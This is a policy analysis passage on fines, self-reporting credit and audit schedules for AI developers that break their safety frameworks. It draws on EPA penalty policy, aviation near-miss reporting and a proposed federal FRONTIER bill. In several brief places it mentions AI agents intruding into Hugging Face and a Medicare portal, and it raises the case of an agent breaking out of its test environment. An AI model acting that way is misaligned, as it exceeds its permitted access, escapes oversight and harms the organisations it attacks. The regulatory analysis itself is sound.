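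If a lapse raised the risk of a catastrophe that never happened, a fine based on actual harm would be zero. Polinsky and Shavell's 2005 survey discusses a similar case, in which a company stores chemicals in a substandard tank that has a 10% chance of rupturing and causing $10 million of harm. The authority can fine the company $10 million if the tank ruptures, or $1 million for using the tank, whether or not it ruptures. Both fines deter equally well if detection is certain and the company can pay, but a company is more likely to be able to pay $1 million.

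For an AI lapse, the second approach multiplies the size of a possible catastrophe by the amount the lapse added to its probability. If skipping an evaluation raised the chance of a $10 billion catastrophe by one in a thousand, the expected harm is $10 million, and dividing by p = 0.25 gives a fine of $40 million. But nobody has an accident record for AI catastrophes like the one engineers have for tanks. If one expert puts the added risk at one in ten thousand and another at one in a hundred, the fine could be $4 million or $400 million.

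The developer's gain is usually easier to estimate than the expected harm, because the developer's accounts and launch forecasts contain much of the evidence. For a lapse that caused no harm, the fine should therefore be at least the estimated gain plus a margin for error. A 25% margin covers an underestimate of up to 20% and raises the fine in the example from $80 million to $100 million. The authority should set a larger fine if credible estimates of the expected harm justify it.

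This may deter some lapses whose benefits exceed their expected harm, and an economist could object to that. But legislators made safety frameworks binding to secure compliance, and a developer that finds a promise too burdensome can openly amend its framework.

### The parts of the calculation

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s *Calculation of the Economic Benefit of Noncompliance* (2005) explains that the agency's civil penalties usually have two parts, the violator's economic benefit from the violation and a "gravity" component for its seriousness. EPA's policy is to recover at least the economic benefit, so that companies that obey the law are not at a disadvantage.

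Since 1984, EPA staff have used a computer model called BEN to calculate, for settlements, how much a violator gained financially by not complying. The model covers costs the violator delayed, such as equipment bought two years late, and costs it avoided, such as wages for the people who would have run the equipment. For delayed costs, the gain is the return the violator could have earned on the money in the meantime.

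The same method would work for safety spending. Suppose a developer postpones a $12 million monitoring system for 18 months and avoids $4 million a year in running costs. If it earns 10% a year on its money, the delay is worth

$12 million × (1.10^1.5 − 1) ≈ $1.8 million.

The avoided costs add $6 million, for a total of $7.8 million before taxes and inflation, which BEN also takes into account.

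BEN requires the date the violation began and the date the company came into compliance, which correspond to the occurrence date and the repair date. It does not use the date the company became aware of the violation. That makes sense for this part of the penalty, since a company should not keep its savings just because nobody noticed the violation.

Saved costs may be only a small part of what an AI developer gains. In the early-release example, the skipped evaluation might have cost $500,000, and the other $19.5 million came from selling the model a month sooner. BEN leaves out such profits, as noted in *EcBen and BEN Model 2021* (2022), a training presentation from NEWMOA, an association of environmental agencies in the northeastern US. EPA considered modelling them but decided this wasn't feasible, so it assesses them case by case.

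The EPA Science Advisory Board's *An Advisory of the Illegal Competitive Advantage Economic Benefit Advisory Panel* (2005) recommended asking how much the violation raised the firm's profits, through higher sales or lower costs. For an early release, the authority would have to estimate what the developer would have earned by launching a month later. That can be difficult if a competitor launched in the same month, or if early customers stayed for years. When a case goes to trial, EPA relies on an expert witness rather than BEN because the other side can cross-examine a person. An AI regulator could use a standard formula for settlements and an expert for contested cases.

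The Science Advisory Board also criticised EPA for leaving the probability of detection out of its calculation. In the monitoring example, a developer with a 25% chance of being caught would pay back $7.8 million one time in four and still gain $5.9 million on average. The gravity component might make up the difference, but only by chance, because EPA does not base it on the probability of detection.

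An AI regulator could base the gravity component on the danger the broken promise was meant to prevent, the number of tests or users affected, and whether other safeguards were still working. It needs a written scale for these factors. EPA's early penalty policies allowed an increase for recalcitrant violators, but negotiators often dropped that increase first because no detailed method supported the amount.

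The basic rule, which sets the minimum fine at the gain divided by the chance of detection, can also be used to set the increase for concealment. A developer that hides a lapse reduces the chance that anyone will find it. If concealment cuts that chance from 25% to 10%, the minimum fine for a $20 million gain rises from $80 million to $200 million. An authority could therefore multiply the fine by 2.5 for concealment of that kind, such as deleting logs or telling staff not to write anything down.

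An authority should increase a fine for repetition only if the lapse began or continued after an earlier penalty. Polinsky and Shavell give two reasons for penalizing repeat offenders more heavily when ordinary fines deter too little. People have more reason to avoid a violation if being caught would also raise the penalty for any later one, and a record of offences shows who may need stronger deterrence. The first reason supports a higher fine only for violations that follow a penalty, so it does not justify one when a single review uncovers three old lapses at a developer that had never been penalized. Those lapses may still show that the developer's controls are weak, which the authority can count when it assesses gravity.

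The last part is the overall cap. A cap set as a percentage of turnover, as in the EU, stays meaningful as a company grows, but turnover is a poor measure of both the gain from a violation and the risk it creates. Such a cap is also too low for young AI companies that spend billions on models before they earn much. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, treats a developer as large if it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. The bill uses that spending to decide which duties apply, but legislators could also base a fine cap on it. For a developer with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in development spending, a 3% cap would be $3 million if based on revenue and $60 million if based on spending.

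### Charging by the day

Per-day penalties increase with the length of a violation, which matters because a longer lapse exposes the public to the risk for longer and usually saves the developer more. The FRONTIER bill allows up to $1 million for each day a violation continues, so the maximum for the 114-day monitoring failure in the earlier example would be $114 million. The developer has a reason to repair the fault quickly because each further day raises the possible penalty.

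When a fine grows with each day of a violation, the audit date can determine most of its size. Suppose two developers unknowingly make the same monitoring error on 2 March. Auditors discover it at one developer on 1 April and at the other on 1 February of the next year, and each developer fixes it the same day. At $1 million a day, the first faces a maximum fine of $30 million and the second $336 million.

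Daily fines can also add up to the largest totals for the lapses that were hardest to find. An ongoing lapse goes undetected for 7.3 months on average if yearly audits each have a 90% chance of catching it. If each audit has only a 25% chance, the average is 42 months, and the total fine is nearly six times as large. A careful developer with a subtle fault could therefore pay far more than a careless one whose fault was obvious.

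G/p also rises when lapses are hard to find, so this pattern isn't always wrong. A developer that chooses a violation because auditors rarely detect it should face a larger fine. But an honest mistake involves no such choice, and a daily fine doesn't distinguish between the two.

An authority that combines a daily charge with the 1/p multiplier also has to avoid counting the difficulty of detection twice. If auditors will eventually find every lapse, p is 1 and the daily charge needs no multiplier, however long the search takes. The multiplier should cover only the chance that the lapse is never discovered or that the authority can't prove it.

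Daily charges work much better if the rate depends on what the developer knew. Before the awareness date, the developer can only choose how carefully to look for lapses. Afterwards, it can repair the fault or stop the activity, so each further day of the lapse is a choice. The table compares a single rate of $200,000 a day with a rate of $20,000 a day before awareness and $500,000 after it, for three lapses of 114 days each.

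| Days before awareness | Days after awareness | Fine at a single rate | Fine at two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | 2 | $22.8 million | $3.2 million |
| 70 | 44 | $22.8 million | $23.4 million |
| 10 | 104 | $22.8 million | $52.2 million |

A developer whose repair takes weeks should be able to stop the charge sooner by suspending the affected activity. In the monitoring example, it could halt the unmonitored tests on the day it noticed the failure. Without this option, it might rush the repair to avoid the higher rate.

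The lower rate brings back developers' incentive not to look for lapses, because a developer that doesn't read its logs never reaches the higher rate. One solution is to start the higher rate when a careful developer would have found the lapse. If the law required developers to review high-risk test logs within 14 days, as suggested earlier, and the developer in the second row had not done so, the higher rate would begin on 16 March and the fine would be $50.3 million.

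A good-faith cap can protect developers that looked for faults. For example, the authority could charge for no more than 90 days before the awareness date if the developer carried out its scheduled reviews, ignored no warnings and concealed nothing. A fault that stayed hidden for 42 months would then add $1.8 million for that period instead of about $25.6 million. The authority should still recover any gain in full, because acting in good faith doesn't entitle the developer to keep it.

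The FRONTIER bill has none of these corrections. Its $1 million daily penalty is a maximum, so a court could charge less for the days before the developer knew of the violation, but the penalty clause lists no factors for deciding the amount. Daily penalties also do little about short, profitable violations. If skipping an evaluation counts as a violation only on release day, the developer that gained $20 million would owe at most $1 million.

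### The limits of fines

A developer cannot pay a fine larger than its assets. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) calls this the "judgment-proof problem". If a company with $5 billion in assets could cause $100 billion of harm, threatening to make it pay for all of that harm deters it no more than threatening to take $5 billion.

Fining the lapse before any harm occurs helps, for the same reason as in the tank example. If the lapse adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of the $100 billion harm, the expected harm is $100 million and the fine at p = 0.25 is $400 million, which the company can pay. But if it adds a 1-in-50 chance, the fine is $8 billion, more than the company owns.

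A low statutory cap can weaken deterrence even when a company could afford a much larger fine. With a cap of $1 million and a 25% chance of being caught, a developer expects to pay at most $250,000, so the fine deters only lapses worth less than that. More frequent audits would not make the fine deter lapses worth more than the cap. Even if the authority caught every lapse, the developer in the early-release example would still be $19 million ahead after paying a $1 million fine.

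This weakness is also common outside AI. Polinsky and Shavell observed that fines for corporate health and safety violations are often tiny compared with the companies' assets. They cite a 1989 study in which monetary sanctions on corporations averaged 33% of the harm caused, though the study left out restitution, civil penalties and private lawsuits.

The fine is also only as reliable as the estimate of p. For the $20 million gain, the minimum is $40 million if p is 50% and $200 million if it is 10%. An authority can't observe p directly, because it can't count the lapses that nobody found, but it could estimate p by comparing two independent searches. Suppose auditors find 20 lapses at a group of developers, a separate log review finds 30, and 10 appear on both lists. The auditors found 10 of the 30 lapses in the log review, which suggests that p for an audit is about one-third. This estimate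 will be too high if both searches tend to find the same obvious lapses, so the authority could also test its auditors with planted faults.

Developers act on the probability of detection they perceive, which may differ from even a correct estimate of p. Polinsky and Shavell point out that stronger enforcement may deter few people until they notice the change. A new AI regulator would therefore benefit from publishing its audit results and penalties early.

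The authority must also include its chance of winning in p. If it detects half of all lapses and can prove half of those, p is 25%. Settlements reflect the same uncertainty. Suppose the authority seeks $80 million, both sides think it has a 60% chance of winning, and a trial would cost each of them $2 million. Any settlement between $46 million and $50 million would leave both better off than a trial. If the authority reached $80 million by dividing the developer's $20 million gain by a 25% chance of detection, without allowing for the chance of losing, the developer would expect to pay only about $12 million.

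Raising the fine can reduce p. Polinsky and Shavell cite work suggesting that when penalties are severe, juries convict less readily and violators try harder to avoid detection. Becker reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe the chance of conviction affects offending more than the size of the punishment. He adds that the leading theories did not explain this. If the same is true of AI developers, an authority would do better to double the number of useful audits than to double the fine, even though the basic formula treats the two as equivalent.

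A fine on the company may not affect the people who made the decision. A manager whose bonus depends on a launch date may accept a risk that the company as a whole would reject. The company can cut that manager's pay or dismiss them, but Polinsky and Shavell argue that these threats are sometimes too weak and that personal liability may also be needed.

### Proposals for larger penalties

Several proposals would raise the low caps. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the final law cut these caps to $1 million and $3 million. Even the original $10 million cap would not have deterred the early release worth $20 million.

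SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, based its largest fines on computing costs. A developer that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have been fined up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train its model, and up to 30% for a later violation. For a model trained with $500 million of computing power, the caps would have been $50 million and $150 million. Basing fines on computing costs would have allowed large penalties against companies with large models but little revenue. But training cost is a poor measure of danger, and Newsom objected to the whole bill for a similar reason, arguing that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered.

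The FRONTIER bill instead relies on its daily penalty, which would apply to every frontier developer, not just large ones. Besides the problem of the audit calendar, start-ups could object that they could face a $60 million penalty for a 60-day lapse, which might bankrupt them. An additional cap tied to revenue or development spending would address much of that objection.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts use punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, to deal with catastrophes too large for any company to pay for. If an AI system caused a small harm in a way that showed it could have caused a catastrophe, the court would add damages for that wider risk, so the developer would pay while it still had the money. Weil also suggested requiring developers to carry liability insurance, which would make more money available for victims.

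Courts would find the punitive damages hard to calculate, since they depend on the same uncertain estimates of catastrophic risk as an expected-harm fine. The US Supreme Court has also indicated that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, so a case with $1 million of harm would usually produce less than $10 million in punitive damages. If nobody was harmed, there is usually no lawsuit in which to award them. For insurance, the difficulty is that insurers have few past losses on which to base premiums, and an insured developer has less reason to avoid a lapse if its premium is the same whether or not it is careful.

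Larger fines for breaking a safety framework could also lead developers to write weaker ones. A developer that faces an $80 million fine for missing a promised evaluation may promise to evaluate models only "where appropriate". The FRONTIER bill would limit this by giving the Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks.

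## Reducing the penalty for developers that report themselves

A fine large enough to make a lapse unprofitable also gives a developer a strong reason to hide it. Self-report credit, a reduced penalty for a developer that finds, reports and repairs its own lapse, can remove that reason. The authority has to make the credit large enough that the developer is better off reporting the lapse than hiding it, but small enough that the lapse remains unprofitable.

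### How large the credit should be

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out the amount. In their model, the authority catches a silent violator with probability p and charges the full fine F. A violator who confesses first pays a smaller fine r and faces no investigation. Anyone who cares only about the average cost confesses if

r ≤ pF.

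In the early-release example, the fine is $80 million and the chance of detection is 25%, so a developer that doesn't report faces an expected fine of $20 million. It would report if doing so reduced the fine to just under $20 million, a credit of about $60 million.

This discount leaves deterrence almost unchanged. A developer that skips the evaluation can expect to lose about $20 million whether it plans to confess or keep quiet. The authority saves the cost of investigating those who confess, and companies that dislike risk can choose a known penalty over an uncertain one. Kaplow and Shavell mention in a footnote that early reports can also limit harm, as when a company reports a toxic spill. For AI lapses this may be the largest benefit, because other organisations may still be exposed to the fault.

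The lapse in the example earned the developer $20 million, so a fine just below that would leave it a small profit. Adding the 25% margin for error suggested earlier removes that profit. It raises the full fine to $100 million, and a developer that reports pays just under $25 million.

The model counts only the fine, but a developer that reports may also face lawsuits and lose customers. If those costs come to X, a developer that reports bears them for certain, while a silent one bears them only if someone finds the lapse. The condition becomes

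r ≤ pF − (1 − p)X.

If a developer would owe injured companies $10 million in lawsuits once its violation became known, the most the authority can fine it for a reported violation without making silence the better choice falls from $20 million to $12.5 million. If the developer would owe more than about $27 million, it does better to stay silent even if the authority forgives the whole fine. The authority can't stop injured companies from suing, so it may have to reduce the fine for developers that report by more than the simple formula suggests, or raise the fine for those that stay silent.

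### Where the calculation fails

The right penalty reduction for self-reporting depends on the chance of detection, which changes after the violation. In *Heterogeneity and Optimal Self-Reporting*, Feess and Walzl studied violators who learn more about their chance of being caught only after the violation, and who can wait for that information before deciding whether to confess.

Suppose half of all lapses turn out to have a 10% chance of detection and half a 40% chance, perhaps because the next audit will cover only some activities. The average is still 25%. If the authority charges every self-reporter just under $20 million, developers with hard-to-find lapses keep quiet and expect to pay $8 million. The others report themselves and pay about $20 million instead of an expected $32 million. The average cost of a lapse falls to about $14 million, and skipping the evaluation is profitable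 again.

A developer that confesses after a leak should get only a small reduction in its penalty. Kaplow and Shavell argue that the reduction should be large when the police have almost no evidence and small when they already have a lot. If a newspaper is about to publish and the chance of detection has reached 95%, the fine for confessing that matches the expected penalty is $76 million. Google confirmed its incidents after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported them, so it would have had a weak claim to a reduction.

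OpenAI's position after the Hugging Face attack was different, because the victim had disclosed the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. Kaplow and Shavell point out that when an authority knows of a harmful act but not who did it, one confession ends the search. The credit should then depend on how likely investigators were to trace the agents. If they had a 50% chance of doing so, the matching fine would be $40 million.

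The model also assumes that violators know what they have done. Kaplow and Shavell acknowledge that some don't, such as a company that uses a chemical without realising that the law regulates it. A developer that never reads its logs has nothing to confess. Credit still makes searching less costly, because the developer expects to pay about $20 million whether or not it looks, plus the cost of the search. To cover that as well, the authority would have to charge no more than

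r ≤ pF − c/π,

where c is the cost of the search and π is the probability that the logs contain a lapse. With even odds, a search that costs $100,000 requires a further discount of only $200,000. But a month of searching at the $500,000 a day that OpenAI's review reportedly costs would require a further $30 million, which is more than the entire $20 million. No credit can pay for a search on that scale, so legislators who want one have to require it.

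### The EPA's Audit Policy

Since the mid-1990s, EPA's Audit Policy has offered reduced penalties to companies that report their own violations. The current version, *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), lists nine conditions. A company that meets all nine pays none of the gravity component of the penalty, and one that meets all but the first gets 75% off that component.

| Condition | What the company must show |
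|---|---|
| Systematic discovery | An environmental audit or a working compliance system found the violation |
| Voluntary discovery | No law, permit, order or settlement required the check that found it |
| Prompt disclosure | The company told EPA in writing within 21 days, or sooner if another law required it |
| Independence | The company came forward before EPA or a third party was likely to expose the violation |
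| Repair | The company corrected the violation, usually within 60 days, and remedied any harm |
| Prevention | The company is taking steps to stop the violation from happening again |
| No repetition | No closely related violation occurred at the site in the past three years, or as part of a pattern across the company's sites in the past five |
| No excluded violation | The violation caused no serious harm or imminent and substantial danger, and did not breach an order or settlement |
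| Cooperation | The company gave EPA the information it needed and did not hide or destroy evidence |

The 21 days start when any officer, director, employee or agent has an "objectively reasonable basis" for believing that a violation has or may have occurred. Contractors who work on site can count too. EPA advises companies to disclose even if they are unsure and let the agency decide, so a company can't extend its own deadline by continuing to investigate.

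Copying the voluntary-discovery condition into an AI law could give developers a reason to keep their required reviews shallow. If the law required them to review high-risk test logs within 14 days, as suggested earlier, they would get no credit for anything the review found. Denying credit makes sense for a lapse that an outside auditor finds, because the auditor will report it anyway, but it makes less sense for a lapse found in a developer's own review, since often only the developer knows about it.

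The independence condition bars credit if EPA is already investigating the site, a whistleblower has come forward, or a citizens' group has announced a lawsuit. But an investigation at one of a company's plants doesn't automatically bar credit at the others. AI regulators need a similar rule so that a scandal at one developer doesn't automatically bar credit for its competitors. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's admission. Treating every developer as under suspicion by then would have discouraged that review.

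EPA reserves the right to recover the economic benefit even from companies that meet every condition, although it may waive an insignificant amount. Recovering the benefit protects competitors that obeyed the law and gives companies a reason to comply on time, since they can't count on keeping the savings from delay. EPA compares this recovery to the interest that taxpayers expect to pay on late tax.

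This approach can give the same figure as Kaplow and Shavell's. In the early-release example, the $80 million fine consists of the $20 million gain plus $60 million. Waiving the $60 million leaves $20 million, which is also what a developer that stays silent expects to pay. The two methods agree whenever the authority sets the full fine at the gain divided by the chance of detection, which EPA doesn't do.

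The 75% discount can be too small. A developer that found the lapse by accident would pay $35 million, so it would do better to stay silent unless its chance of being caught was above 44%. EPA has a good reason to reward companies for searching, but it could also get them to search by requiring it and penalising those that don't.

The terms were still in force in June 2026, when EPA listed the same discounts, deadlines and exclusions on its website. Companies now disclose civil violations through an online system that can process routine cases automatically. Butler Snow's *EPA's "Compliance First" Orientation Offers Opportunity For Regulated Entities* (2026) describes a December 2025 memo in which the agency told its staff to favour helping companies comply over drawn-out enforcement, with the Audit Policy as a main tool. But the credit remains discretionary and can shift with each administration,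 as Mondaq's *Environmental Self-Audits* warns. An AI developer deciding whether to report a lapse that could cost it tens of millions of dollars would need a firmer promise of credit, preferably in the statute.

EPA opposes state laws that give companies immunity for violations they disclose or let them keep their environmental audits secret. It argues that secrecy can hide the cause of a violation from investigators and from people it has harmed. As a compromise, EPA promises not to routinely request audit reports to look for violations, but it can demand information once it has independent evidence of a violation. AI regulators could make the same promise about developers' internal reviews.

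### Whether companies that report then comply better

If companies improve after reporting their own violations, a regulator can spend less time on them. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) studied industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. It tested whether those that used the Audit Policy and committed to police themselves then had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and whether regulators scrutinised them less.

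On average, both happened. The evidence was strong for facilities with clean compliance records, but Toffel and Short found no such effects at those with poor records. Regulators seem to have recognised the difference, because they gave those with clean records an "inspection holiday" and did not significantly reduce scrutiny of the rest. In the published version, Toffel and Short (2011) concluded that the improvement justified the lighter enforcement that disclosers received.

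Companies choose whether to disclose, and some that do may already have decided to improve, which weakens the case that the policy caused the improvement. This matters less to a regulator choosing where to send inspectors, who only needs disclosure to be a reliable sign of good behaviour. Toffel and Short argue that such a sign is reliable only if companies would lose too much by faking it. If reduced penalties left companies with nothing to lose by confessing, poorly run companies would confess as readily as well-run ones, and regulators would learn little from disclosure.

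The violations companies disclose are mostly small. *Big field, small potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared them with the violations the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. More than 90% of the disclosed violations concerned reporting and record-keeping rather than, for example, emissions. Companies might disclose minor violations to distract regulators from larger ones, but the pattern could also arise because paperwork errors are easier to find.

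The evidence conflicts on whether the threat of enforcement encourages disclosure. *Corporate Self Policing and the Environment* compared all 551 companies that used the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that did not use it and whose violations came to light in other ways. It found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased use of the policy. But *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that enforcement pressure made companies more likely to disclose, as the economic model predicts. *Virtue or Else*, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, reports a later finding by Short that companies keep their promises to police themselves more reliably when regulators watch them than when regulators merely warn them.

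The popularity of EPA's penalty discount is weaker evidence for it, because companies can be expected to like lower penalties. Goldberg Segalla's *Changes in EPA Audit Policy QA Promotes Voluntary Self Disclosure* reports that about 28,000 facilities disclosed violations between 1995 and 2020. In EPA's survey of companies that had used the policy, 88% said they would use it again.

AI regulators should be cautious about relying on this research because it covers many industrial sites, a lot of them with years of inspection records. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and their compliance records have barely begun. A regulator could reduce fines for self-reporting from the start but wait several years before offering fewer audits.

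### Confidential reports of near misses

Aviation regulators also collect reports of events that nearly caused an accident. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach about six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

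The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 the FAA gave the job of collecting reports to NASA, the US space agency, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA removes names and other identifying details from the reports, then publishes what it learns.

A pilot who reports a violation to NASA within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension even if the FAA discovers the violation another way, though the FAA can still record it. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not involve a crime or accident, and the pilot must not have committed another violation in the past five years.

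*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) cites aviation as a model and proposes that AI developers also report potential harms that did not occur. The incentive would be access to other developers' information about risks and safeguards, available only to those that contribute reports, rather than a smaller fine. Details of model development would go only to governments. Such a system might have spread a warning like United's. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already agreed to share some information about vulnerabilities and threats through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but how they use the agreement is unclear.

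Removing names from near-miss reports would protect AI developers much less than it protects pilots. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, but anyone in the AI industry could probably identify a frontier developer from a description of its model. Legislators would therefore have to protect the reports by restricting their use. For example, they could bar the enforcement agency from using a report as evidence but let it prove the lapse from other sources.

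The FAA has a separate programme for companies, and one case shows how it can fail to protect people after a company reports itself. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. It then kept flying them for about another week, on 1,451 flights, with the consent of an FAA supervisor. Inspections later found cracks in six of the aircraft. The FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine in 2008 and settled for $7.5 million the next year.

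### What AI laws offer so far

The three state laws give no express credit for self-reporting. Article 99 of the EU's AI Act directs authorities to consider, when setting a fine, whether and to what extent the company itself reported the infringement. But Article 101, which governs fines on providers of general-purpose models, lists no such factor.

Two other American measures from 2025 offer something closer to a credit. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, rewards companies for looking for violations by giving a company a defence if it discovered its violation through testing, including tests in which people deliberately attack the system. But the defence depends on how the company found the violation rather than on whether it told the state, and the Act mainly bans certain harmful uses of AI rather than enforcing safety frameworks.

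The federal RISE Act, a bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would give developers a safe harbour from some lawsuits over errors made when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems. To keep this protection, developers would have to publish documentation about their models and update it, including when they discover new ways a model fails. The bill deals with private lawsuits, so it would not reduce a regulator's fine. But the threat of private lawsuits can also keep developers from reporting problems, and the bill shows how legislators could limit that threat.

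State attorneys general could publish a credit policy without new legislation, since EPA's policy is itself guidance on how the agency settles cases. The low caps on fines would make such a policy weak. With a $1 million cap and a 25% chance of detection, a developer that expected reporting to cause more than about $333,000 in other losses would stay silent even if the state forgave the whole fine. Credit can influence large developers only if the fine for failing to report is much higher.

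### Conditions for an AI version

An authority with adequate fines could waive the gravity component on these terms:

- The developer reports the lapse within 21 days of the awareness date, which is the day anyone responsible for security, testing or incident response had a reasonable basis for believing that it had occurred. Shorter deadlines for incidents still apply.
- The developer stops the affected activity at once and completes the repair within 60 days, unless the authority agrees to a longer plan.
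- From the awareness date, the developer preserves all relevant logs, alerts and messages, along with a copy of each affected model.
- The developer warns each affected organisation within 72 hours of identifying it, even if the cause is still unknown.
- The developer has had no notice of a similar lapse in the past three years.
- The developer repays whatever it gained from the lapse.

The duty to stop the activity prevents a repeat of the Southwest case. The duty to warn other organisations covers cases like the Medicare intrusion, in which a prompt report to a regulator alone would have left the agency's portal exposed. The authority should treat two lapses as similar if they breach the same duty and have the same cause, even if they involve different models. Otherwise, a developer that releases a new model every few months could repeatedly claim credit for reporting the same broken monitoring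 system.

The credit should also shrink as the next audit approaches. The 21-day deadline prevents a developer from waiting only if the authority can prove when the developer learned of the violation. When it can't, a shrinking credit still gives the developer a reason to report early. The table applies one possible schedule to the $80 million fine.

| When the developer reports | Gravity component waived | Fine | Chance of detection above which reporting is cheaper |
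|---|---|---|---|
| More than 6 months before the audit | 100% | $20 million | 25% |
| 3 to 6 months before | 75% | $35 million | 44% |
| 1 to 3 months before | 50% | $50 million | 63% |
| Less than 1 month before | 25% | $65 million | 81% |
| After an auditor or outsider has raised the matter | None | $80 million | Not applicable |

This schedule suits only an authority whose audits find most lapses. If an approaching audit has a 50% chance of finding the lapse, a developer that stays silent pays $40 million on average, so it would not report in the last three months before the audit. The authority would then have to keep waiving at least two-thirds of the gravity component until the audit began, and more if its audits were even weaker.

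### The case against leniency

In the model, a developer expects to lose the same amount whether or not it reports itself, so credit doesn't make it cheaper for a wealthy company to break a rule. But the authority has to estimate the chance of detection, and if its estimate is too low, it will charge self-reporters too little. Recovering the developer's gain limits the damage from that mistake, because a developer that repays everything it gained has no profit left, however much the credit reduces the rest of the penalty.

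Developers could also flood the authority with trivial reports to look cooperative. This is a realistic concern given the Audit Policy's record, and every report takes up the authority's time. The authority could have developers enter minor lapses in a register for the next auditor to check. It should also give credit only for the lapse reported, so that a developer that reports late paperwork ten times gets no leniency for a skipped evaluation.

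The public may suspect that the authority and the developer are settling serious matters in private. EPA addresses this concern by publishing its compliance agreements. An AI authority could do the same after removing details that would help attackers. Naming the developer would preserve some of the deterrent effect of bad publicity.

Whether the most dangerous lapses should qualify is harder to decide. EPA excludes violations that cause serious harm or may have created an imminent and substantial danger, though by 2000 it had never used that exclusion to refuse credit. Under a similar exclusion, AI developers would face the full fine for reporting the lapses that the authority most needs to know about. A better rule would give a smaller credit for dangerous lapses, perhaps half of the gravity component, since legislators would understandably not want to forgive a developer whose lapse nearly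 caused a catastrophe. It would exclude only lapses that the developer committed or concealed deliberately. In the example, the developer would pay $50 million rather than $80 million. This reduction would make it report only if its chance of being caught was above 63%, so the authority would still need a separate penalty for failing to report.

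## Tying penalties to audit and evaluation schedules

The fines and credits discussed so far depend on the chance of catching a lapse, which depends largely on who audits the developer, when and how often. The federal FRONTIER bill, H.R. 9925, has the most detailed schedule of checks legislators have proposed for AI developers. It would fine a developer that answers an assessment late, but has no clear penalty for one that answers on time and then doesn't fix the fault.

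### The bill's schedule

The bill, which the U.S. House of Representatives received on 23 July 2026, sorts developers into three tiers. Every developer of a model above 10^26 operations must report critical safety incidents and publish a report on each new or substantially modified model. Large developers must also follow a published safety framework and hire an outside auditor each year. Very large developers are those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They must also hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body the government licenses to assess developers' risk controls.

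The yearly auditor checks whether the developer kept the promises in its framework. The IVO judges whether the framework and the controls are good enough, which under the bill means a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In the earlier example, the auditor could report that monitoring had stopped. The IVO could object even if the monitoring had run as promised, because what the developer promised was too weak.

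| Duty | Who owes it | Deadline | Fine under the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of compliance with the framework | Large developer | Every year | Up to $1 million a day |
| Assessment report | IVO | At least every 6 months | None, but the IVO can lose its licence |
| Written reply on recommended repairs | Very large developer | 14 days after the report | Up to $1 million a day |
| Summary for the government, with the IVO's opinion of the reply | Very large developer | 30 days after the report | Up to $1 million a day |
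| Supplemental report when an earlier finding no longer holds | IVO | 7 days after the IVO determines this | None, but the IVO can lose its licence |
| Reply to a supplemental report | Very large developer | 7 days to the IVO, 21 days to the government | Up to $1 million a day |
| Carrying out the recommended repair | Very large developer | None | None expressly |

The IVO sends its report to the developer and the government at the same time, so the developer cannot soften it first. The yearly audit report goes to the developer, which has 30 days to publish it and pass on a redacted copy. Neither kind of report has to include the date a lapse began or the date the developer learned of it.

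The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could order an assessment at any time, for example after a critical safety incident or a substantial modification. The bill doesn't require one, so a major update might go unexamined until the next regular report. The IVO, by contrast, must send a supplemental report within seven days of determining that new information, new capabilities or a material change to a model undermines an earlier finding. But the bill sets no limit on how long the IVO may take to make that determination. A deadline that started when the IVO had facts supporting a reasonable belief that the finding was undermined would limit this delay.

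The bill uses that trigger for incident reports, which developers must send within 72 hours. It also defines incidents more broadly than the state laws do. Unauthorised access to model weights and loss of control of a model count even if nobody is hurt. An agent that breaks out of its test environment would probably qualify, although the bill does not define "loss of control".

Nobody could count on a report from these checks until about two years after the bill became law. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the duty to hire an IVO would start a year after the first licence went to an IVO with capacity to take on work. The first report would take another six months.

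### What the penalties miss

Suppose an IVO reports on 1 March that a developer's monitoring misses a third of its high-risk tests, and recommends a repair. The developer must reply by 15 March. A reply on 14 April would be 30 days late and could bring a fine of up to $30 million. But if the developer replies on time that it intends to finish the repair by June, and has done nothing a year later, no violation listed in the penalty clause for assessments plainly covers its inaction.

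An enforcer could try to act indirectly. If the developer wrote the repair into its safety framework, it would have to comply, and each day of delay could cost it $1 million. But a developer that understood this would put the promise in a letter instead. An enforcer could also allege a material misrepresentation in the 30-day summary, but it would need evidence that the developer had misdescribed its plans. A developer that meant to make the repair but then gave it low priority has not obviously misrepresented anything.

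The Under Secretary must also write rules on the "circumstances mandating corrective action", and those rules could require the repair. But the penalty clause, which lists the subsections a developer can be fined for breaching, doesn't mention these rules. The bill refers elsewhere to "corrective action obligations under this section", which suggests that its drafters thought the section created such obligations.

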